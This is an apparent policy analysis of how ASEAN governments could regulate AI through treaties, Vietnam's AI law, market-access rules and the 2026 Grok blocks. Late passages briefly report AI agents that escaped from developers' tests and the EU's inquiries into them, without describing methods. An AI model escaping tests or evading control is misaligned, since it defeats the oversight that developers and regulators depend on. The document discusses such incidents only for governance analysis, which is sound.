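The ASEAN Specialised Meteorological Centre (ASMC) could see fires by satellite whether or not Indonesia cooperated, while the AI network can learn about a hidden fault only if a member, a company or a victim reports it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credits ASEAN's voluntary approach with giving very different countries room to catch up, "albeit at a cost". One drawback is that members can easily join a voluntary body and then neglect it.

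### The argument for a binding treaty

In Modern Diplomacy, Kyle Dane Ballogan calls for a binding agreement, arguing that voluntary guides cannot align national rules on risks that cross borders, such as disinformation and weak cybersecurity. He briefly cites the haze agreement as an example of ASEAN members accepting obligations by treaty. He looks to the European Union's AI Act for the proposed agreement's content. The Act sets stricter duties for riskier systems, provides for penalties and technical assistance, and phases in its requirements.

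Trajano, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, also wants more binding rules. In its guide, ASEAN promises AI that serves human well-being, but people already use AI to make deepfakes during elections. Common rules would make it harder for people who misuse AI to exploit gaps between national laws. Trajano also expects clearer rules to attract investment, but ASEAN has no parliament that could pass binding ones.

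An ASEAN treaty that copied the wording of the EU's AI Act would have a serious enforcement problem. In the EU, the European Commission can fine a developer, and the European Court of Justice can rule against a government that fails to apply the law. The ASEAN treaty would leave both tasks to the member governments.

The haze agreement also offers little evidence that binding treaties bring results. Indonesia took more than twelve years to join it, then withheld its concession maps. An ASEAN treaty on AI could do worse, because Indonesia was at least an ASEAN member, while the United States and China would not be bound even if all eleven members ratified the treaty.

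The states that matter most for scam compounds, by contrast, are inside ASEAN. A treaty could commit Cambodia and Myanmar to joint inspections or fixed deadlines for answering requests about a site. They would probably be slow to ratify it for much the same reasons as Indonesia, since some officials profit from the present arrangement.

The haze record is a weaker objection to an AI treaty aimed at foreign developers. The haze agreement asked each state to control its own land, so others could enforce it only by judging that state. An AI treaty could instead commit every member to set the same conditions for foreign developers, such as reporting serious incidents to all members at once, and no government would have to criticise another. Members would have what Ballogan calls "collective leverage", because a developer would find it harder to ignore a market of nearly 700 million people than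 one of six million. The obstacle would be competition for investment, since a state that stayed out could offer AI companies easier terms.

ASEAN also has a better precedent for a strict treaty than the haze agreement. In 1995 all ten states of Southeast Asia signed a treaty in Bangkok that bans nuclear weapons from the region. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, then ask the treaty's executive committee to send a fact-finding mission. If the committee cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority. These procedures go much further than anything in the haze agreement, and the same governments accepted them while holding firmly to non-interference.

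Southeast Asian states could easily accept the Bangkok treaty's ban on nuclear weapons because none of them had any or planned to build them. Most ASEAN members are in a similar position with the most capable AI models. Promising to admit inspectors to any project that trains such a model would be easy for them now, and probably harder once a national champion had started one. But the treaty also shows the limits of an agreement among states that lack the technology. By the end of 2024, none of the five recognised nuclear powers had signed the protocol written for them.

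An AI treaty would take time. ASEAN's members signed a regional digital economy pact on 14 November 2026, having negotiated it since 2023. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the pact reflected members' different states of readiness (CNA, *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*, 2026). If talks on an AI treaty began in 2027 and moved at the same pace, governments would sign it in about 2030 and then have to ratify it. A text that named particular kinds of model would be out of date by then, so the treaty would need a quick way to update its technical rules.

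### The gap between members

Governments that can barely staff an AI office will hesitate to accept duties to test models or investigate incidents. In September 2025, Trajano reported that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had no national AI strategy or agency, although Cambodia had begun consulting the public on a draft strategy that June. Ballogan also counts Timor-Leste among the least prepared ASEAN members. By contrast, Singapore has had a national AI strategy since 2019 and a toolkit for testing AI systems since 2022, and Malaysia opened a national AI office in 2024.

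Many of the scam compounds are in Cambodia and Myanmar, two of the least prepared countries. A government with no AI specialists would struggle even to tell another member which tools the gangs were using, though better AI policy would not close the compounds.

Because ASEAN decides by consensus, the least prepared members can slow everyone else. Trajano warns that if these three countries fall further behind, they could delay binding rules for the whole region. Negotiators could also keep the duties light enough for every member to meet already, but such duties would add little to the guides.

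ASEAN dealt with this problem in trade by giving Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Viet Nam several more years than the older members to cut their tariffs. Its charter also lets some members go ahead with an economic commitment while others wait, if all members agree. It is debatable whether AI safety counts as an economic commitment, but Malaysia listed the network among its economic deliverables, and the digital ministers' work belongs to ASEAN's economic pillar. Singapore, Malaysia and Viet Nam could therefore begin exchanging test results and incident reports, and the others could join when they had the staff.

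### Singapore's proposal for a UN convention

Singapore has also raised AI safety outside ASEAN. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that a "Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" was among the options governments should consider. He also suggested an international institution to set technical standards, giving the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. Turkey's president similarly called for a common legal framework.

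Balakrishnan raised the idea of a convention tentatively and had not published a draft. At an Asia Society event in New York, he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" and cited the agreements on the law of the sea and climate change (IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026)). He was blunter about the danger, saying that anyone who claimed absolute control of an AI system's kill switch "is fooling you".

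In the same week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The declaration calls for binding international government oversight of the most capable models instead of self-regulation by companies. It is not itself legally binding, so signing it committed Singapore to little.

A framework convention lets governments postpone the hardest decisions. They first adopt a treaty with general aims, a regular conference, a secretariat and reporting duties. Because this treaty imposes few obligations, many states can join. Once it is in force, the parties negotiate protocols with specific limits. Each protocol is a separate treaty that binds only the states that ratify it.

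This sequence of a convention followed by a protocol can work quickly. Governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, and in September 1987 they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. The process was much slower for climate change. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol entered into force only in 2005, without the United States.

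The parties to ASEAN's haze agreement have never adopted a protocol to it, although they meet regularly and have faced repeated haze. They lacked a source state that wanted a stricter rule. The haze record therefore gives little reason to expect that regular meetings alone will lead to binding limits.

Helpfully, a few companies make the most capable AI models, just as a few chemical companies made most of the gases that damaged the ozone layer. But the chemical companies could develop substitutes to sell, and the American government was among the strongest supporters of the Montreal Protocol. AI developers have no substitute product that would make up for holding back a model. In September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

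The negotiators of an AI convention could avoid some of the haze agreement's problems by writing the first protocol alongside the convention, or at least setting a date for it. They could also copy the Montreal Protocol's rule that a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals already covered and bind every party to the change. These terms would make the convention more useful, but they would also give the United States and China more reason to stay out.

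Incident reporting might suit a first protocol because it restricts developers less than a limit on what they may build. Two days before Balakrishnan's speech, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, argued that countries with different regulations could still find common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

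### Singapore's year in the chair

Singapore will have more influence within ASEAN in 2027, when it takes over the chair. In June 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced plans to align members' approaches to AI governance and make it easier to move data across borders (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*). Singapore also wants to promote shared AI tools and help small companies adopt AI (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*).

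These priorities are mostly commercial, but Teo set them out a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and the government has sounded more worried since. In October Balakrishnan discussed the coming chairmanship at a conference in Singapore and warned of risks from increasingly autonomous AI agents (CNA's *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair* (2026)). "Aligning approaches" is broad enough to include a common incident form or shared tests of how AI agents behave. Singapore will also be asking Indonesia for a regional platform on haze during its chairmanship, and may not want to press its neighbours hard on both subjects.

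### What the developers have promised

Promises among ASEAN governments would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because the developers were not party to them. The most important commitments on escaped agents and faulty models have to come from the companies that build them and the governments that regulate those companies. ASEAN has channels to those governments, including yearly digital work plans with the United States and with China. In November 2026 Malaysia called for ASEAN and China to cooperate more closely on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). So far these channels have produced plans and statements but no duty to warn anyone.

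At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore signed a ministerial statement at the same summit.

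Several large developers have since published such frameworks, but they can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Neither company needed a government's permission. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers can be fined there for false statements about compliance, but Southeast Asian governments cannot enforce that law.

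How far an ASEAN state can check a company's pledge depends on what the company promised. Anyone can see whether the company has published a safety framework on its website. Anyone with an account can also test a released model, and local testers may notice problems that American ones miss. In late 2024 Singapore organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models, in English and their own languages. A similar exercise could test whether a model that refuses to write a scam message in English will write it in Khmer.

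Promises about unreleased models and secure test networks are much harder to verify. Greenpeace could check Asia Pulp and Paper's promise to stop clearing forest against satellite pictures of its suppliers' land, but no outsider could have checked Anthropic's test runs in a similar way.

Some developers let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release, and Singapore's AI safety institute could ask for the same access. But these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can limit what the testers see. A developer that wanted good relations with Singapore might agree, but it would have little reason to offer the same access to Laos, which might not have anyone to carry out the tests.

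## National AI laws and foreign developers

No ASEAN government can make an American developer open its test records in California, but each can pass a market-access law, which sets conditions for AI systems used in the country. A supplier that does not meet them may not offer its system there. Officials in Hanoi can apply such a law by judging whether a product is safe enough for a Vietnamese hospital, without judging whether the United States supervises its companies properly, a kind of judgement that non-interference discourages.

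This approach also has a firmer legal basis than Singapore's haze law, which punishes those responsible for fires in Sumatra for the effects in Singapore. People use a chatbot inside the country that regulates it, so ordinary territorial jurisdiction covers the service.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 March 2026, applies to foreign as well as Vietnamese organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. Many of its concepts come from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*.

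The law sorts AI systems into three risk classes. A high-risk system could do significant damage to people's lives, health or rights, or to the national interest. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

The provider, whoever puts the system on the market under their own name, chooses its risk class. The provider must notify the science ministry before launching a medium-risk or high-risk system. A high-risk system also needs an assessment showing that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human control. An approved outside body must assess some high-risk systems, and providers may assess the rest themselves.

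A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs outside certification, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. In February 2026 the government consulted on a further requirement for local operations, but it left this out of the decree it signed in April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

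The official list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August and is narrower than the law's definition suggests. The law firm Morrison Foerster counts 46 systems: 31 in transport, seven concerning ethnicity and religion, and eight across education, healthcare, banking and litigation. The list has no category for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so the strictest rules affect the leading developers mainly when someone builds their models into a listed system.

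Even then, the provider is usually the company that sells the finished product. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that a provider must disclose only information it lawfully holds and controls. A start-up in Hanoi that builds a teaching tool on an American model could truthfully say it has no records of how the developer tested that model.

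### The request for a moratorium

Two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked Vietnam to postpone it for 18 months. According to Kashyap, the association argued that businesses needed more time to prepare. Vietnam went ahead on schedule. It had already given older systems 12 or 18 months to comply, depending on the sector, so a delay would mainly have helped companies launching new systems.

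The companies had a point, because the government had not finished preparing. It issued the main implementing decree only on 30 April. The decree set the deadlines for incident reports, which the law had left open (72 hours for urgent cases and five working days for other serious ones). Operators that wanted to use the transition period had to file a notice and a compliance plan on a national portal by 30 June, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. But Tilleke & Gibbins reported on 5 June that the portal had not opened and the government had announced no formal alternative.

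The delays gave the industry part of what it had asked for. Until mid-August, companies had no official list of high-risk systems, so officials could hardly have punished a supplier for misclassifying a system. During the transition, officials can still suspend an older system if they decide it risks causing serious damage.

### Fines, suspension and compensation

Under Article 29, a company that breaks the law may face an administrative fine or prosecution, and must pay for any damage it causes. The article gives no amounts and leaves the government to set the fines.

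Vietnam's fines in related fields vary widely. A decree on the digital technology industry sets a maximum fine of 200 million dong, or less than US$8,000, for organisations (Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026)). It takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). The decree probably does not cover the AI law, which replaced the AI provisions of the digital technology statute. Vietnam can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its previous year's revenue for breaking the rules on sending personal data abroad, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam issues cybersecurity and personal data protection sanctions decree*. A company with revenue of US$20 billion could therefore be fined up to US$1 billion.

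In October Vietnam's government proposed tougher general rules on administrative penalties. The draft would raise the maximum fine for organisations to 3 billion dong, a little over US$110,000, according to Dân trí's *Đề xuất nâng mức phạt vi phạm hành chính tối đa* (2026). It would also let officials cut off internet and digital infrastructure services to those who ignore a penalty, according to *Đề xuất tạm hoãn xuất cảnh, ngừng cung cấp điện, nước, internet* (2026) in the government newspaper Báo Chính phủ. A large AI company would barely notice the fine, so losing its Vietnamese customers would be the more serious penalty.

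The AI law also puts indirect pressure on suppliers. If a high-risk system harms a patient even though the hospital followed all the rules, the hospital must normally compensate the patient. It can recover the money from the supplier only if the two had agreed on this, so a sensible hospital would insist on such a clause before buying.

Kashyap similarly argues that regulators may find a foreign company hard to reach but can always contact the Vietnamese bank or hospital that chose its model. He suggests that the contract also require advance notice of changes to the model and allow the institution to stop using it temporarily.

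### Rules elsewhere in ASEAN

The other members have narrower rules or are still drafting. Malaysia's digital minister told parliament on 5 October that the government would table an AI Governance Bill early in 2027. In Indonesia, two presidential regulations, one on an AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, were still awaiting signature in September. Modern Diplomacy reports that the Philippine Congress also has draft legislation, and that in January 2024 the speaker of its lower house promised to present ASEAN with a framework based on it in 2026. ASEAN's AI commitments remained voluntary at the end of that year.

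Singapore has a few narrow laws, such as a 2024 ban on realistic digital fakes of election candidates, but relies largely on existing regulators. In 2024 its central bank reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices, such as testing a system before and after launch and asking suppliers to give notice when they change a model. The central bank cannot fine a bank for departing from this guidance, but it licenses and inspects banks, so few are likely to ignore it. Indonesia's banking regulator has also issued guidance.

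### The blocks on Grok

A government can block an AI service without having an AI law. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, because users were making sexualised images of real people with it (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Indonesia's communications ministry took up the matter on 7 January (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access*) and blocked the chatbot three days later (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*).

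Malaysia's regulator had already warned the company. RSIS (2026) notes that the existing safeguards depended largely on users reporting images that had already been made. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), Malaysia also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings when it suspended the service on 11 January, but did not specify what the proceedings would involve. The Philippines announced its own ban four days later.

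| Country | Block | Access returned | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Conditionally, from 1 February | Written commitment to obey Indonesian law; continuing checks |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Late January, after nearly two weeks | Extra safeguards, which the regulator did not describe |
| Philippines | Announced 15 January | By 26 January | Company agreed to safety measures |

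ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that Indonesia, too, had already restored access to Grok, but the ministry announced this only on 1 February. According to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the ministry had begun processing Grok's return at that point.

X Corp, which runs the social network X, negotiated with both governments. It told Indonesia in writing that it had restricted access to certain features and would improve its service and comply with the law. Its representatives also met Malaysia's regulators, according to Republic World (2026). Marketing-Interactive reports that an Indonesian official said the ministry would keep checking whether the measures worked and could block Grok again.

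Indonesia obtained a written commitment in about three weeks, while Singapore had not prosecuted a company under its haze law in more than a decade. The ministry did not have to prove a case in court, collect a fine or ask the American government for help. It had used the same method in July 2022, blocking PayPal, Yahoo and the games platform Steam for failing to register with it. The companies registered, and access returned within about a week.

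But the blocks were only part of the pressure on X. Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations of Grok the same week. In mid-January, before any of the three Southeast Asian governments had restored access, the company stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This limit applied worldwide, but the company barred users from generating new images of that kind only where they were illegal, so a country without a law against them would have gained less.

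It is also hard to tell how well the measures worked. Malaysia's regulator did not say what the company had changed, and outsiders could not repeat Indonesia's checks without knowing what officials had tested.

### What the European Union can demand

Vietnam's list of high-risk systems leaves out general-purpose models, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to its source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

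Vietnam's law gives officials some similar powers. Article 28 requires companies under inspection to hand over technical files, logs and training data that help establish the cause of an incident. But the decree generally doesn't require providers to include source code, model parameters or raw training data in the files they prepare before launch.

A developer has much more to lose in the EU than in Vietnam, because the EU's economy is roughly 40 times as large. European rules can also change products elsewhere, when a company finds it cheaper to follow the European rule everywhere than to maintain two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

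AI companies will probably limit some safeguards to the regions that require them, but not others. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a correction made in training would usually reach users in Jakarta as well. A filter on a model's answers is much easier to limit to one region, as X did with its image restrictions. Southeast Asian governments therefore cannot count on European regulators to protect their own citizens.

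The Commission has also been slow to use its new powers. It had questioned Anthropic and OpenAI for weeks about the AI agents that escaped from tests before Bloomberg reported, on 4 December, that it planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The companies may argue that the Act's exemptions for research and testing cover those incidents. The drafters left this unclear, so the Commission would then have to settle it.

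Foreign developers may withhold products even from a market as large as the EU. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release an upcoming model that handled both images and text there because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable.

### What ASEAN governments could add by acting together

ASEAN's eleven members have more people than the EU but only about a fifth of its economic output. So even together they would have less leverage over a developer than the Commission does, though their combined economy is roughly eight times the size of Vietnam's.

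The blocks on Grok came close to joint action without any ASEAN decision. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which together have more than 400 million people, announced them within five days of one another. But each country then set its own terms and restored access when it was satisfied. Malaysia restored access while Indonesia was still negotiating, which relieved some of the pressure on X.

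The three governments could instead have agreed on one list of safeguards and one test, and kept Grok blocked until it passed. Their regulators could have arranged this by telephone, without criticising another ASEAN government. The governments with the fewest specialists could also have relied on the others' test results.

Shared assessments would work for ordinary approvals too. Article 32 of Vietnam's law encourages international cooperation on recognising assessment results. If Vietnam and Malaysia both accepted an assessment done in Singapore, a supplier would pay for only one. The governments would first have to agree on what to test, including how a model performs in Vietnamese and Malay. They would also rely on Singapore to be strict with companies whose investment it wants.

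### Assets, evidence and the home state

How far Singapore could get in its haze cases depended largely on whether a company had assets in Singapore, whether investigators could obtain evidence, and whether Indonesia would help. AI suppliers differ from plantation companies in all three respects.

Some foreign developers have local assets. OpenAI has an office in Singapore, and American cloud companies, which also sell access to AI models, have committed billions of dollars to data centres in Malaysia. But a company can close an office quickly, and a government that wants more data centres will hesitate to threaten those it has.

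Access to customers gives a government more leverage than either. A plantation company that loses its buyers in Singapore can sell its pulp to China instead, but a chatbot company that loses its Indonesian customers cannot replace them with Malaysian ones, because it could have sold to those Malaysians anyway.

Requiring evidence for market access also changes who suffers when evidence is missing. Under the original haze law, Singapore had to build a case against a company, and the company risked a fine of at most S$5,000 for refusing to answer questions. A supplier that needs certification in Vietnam cannot sell there until it produces its evidence.

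However, the evidence covers only the product on sale. Vietnam's law governs AI activities in Vietnam, so it would be hard to apply to a test of an unreleased model in California, at least until the model damaged something in Vietnam. If Vietnamese inspectors asked for the logs afterwards, they would have to trust the developer to send all of them.

The developer's home state matters less than the home state did with haze, because a government can block a service without help from abroad, but it can still retaliate. RSIS cites a Politico report that the US State Department threatened Britain over its investigation of Grok. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. Vietnam sells close to a third of its exports to the United States, so its government has to consider the risk of retaliation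 as well as the law before it suspends an American model. Several governments acting together would be harder to punish than one.

### Where market access gives little leverage

Downloadable models largely escape this kind of law. Vietnam can forbid a hospital to use an unapproved open-weight model, because the hospital needs a licence and inspectors can visit it, but it cannot easily stop someone from running the same model on a laptop. A developer that gives its model away may also earn nothing in Vietnam and so lose no revenue from a ban. While Grok was blocked, a determined user could still have made similar images with downloaded software or reached Grok through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

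Criminals do not comply with market-access rules. Vietnam's law prohibits using AI to deceive people, but a gang in a Cambodian scam compound will not notify Vietnam's science ministry before launching a chatbot. Governments can do more by regulating the legitimate companies that such gangs depend on. In September 2025, Singapore's police ordered Meta to act against scammers impersonating government officials on Facebook, with a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply. A similar order could have affected the paid advertisements that the Cambodian network used to find Indonesian victims.

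A developer may also prefer to leave a small market than comply with its laws. In August 2023 Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, a country of about 40 million people, to avoid paying publishers under a new law. When an AI company leaves, some of the harm falls on the banks and hospitals that rely on its model. A government's threat to block a service therefore becomes less credible as more of the country's institutions use it.

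Suppose a developer makes a profit of $30 million a year in Vietnam and $1 million in Laos, and meeting either country's safety rules would cost $2 million a year. It would comply in Vietnam and leave Laos. If Laos accepted Vietnam's assessment and the extra paperwork cost $100,000, the developer would make more money by staying in both.
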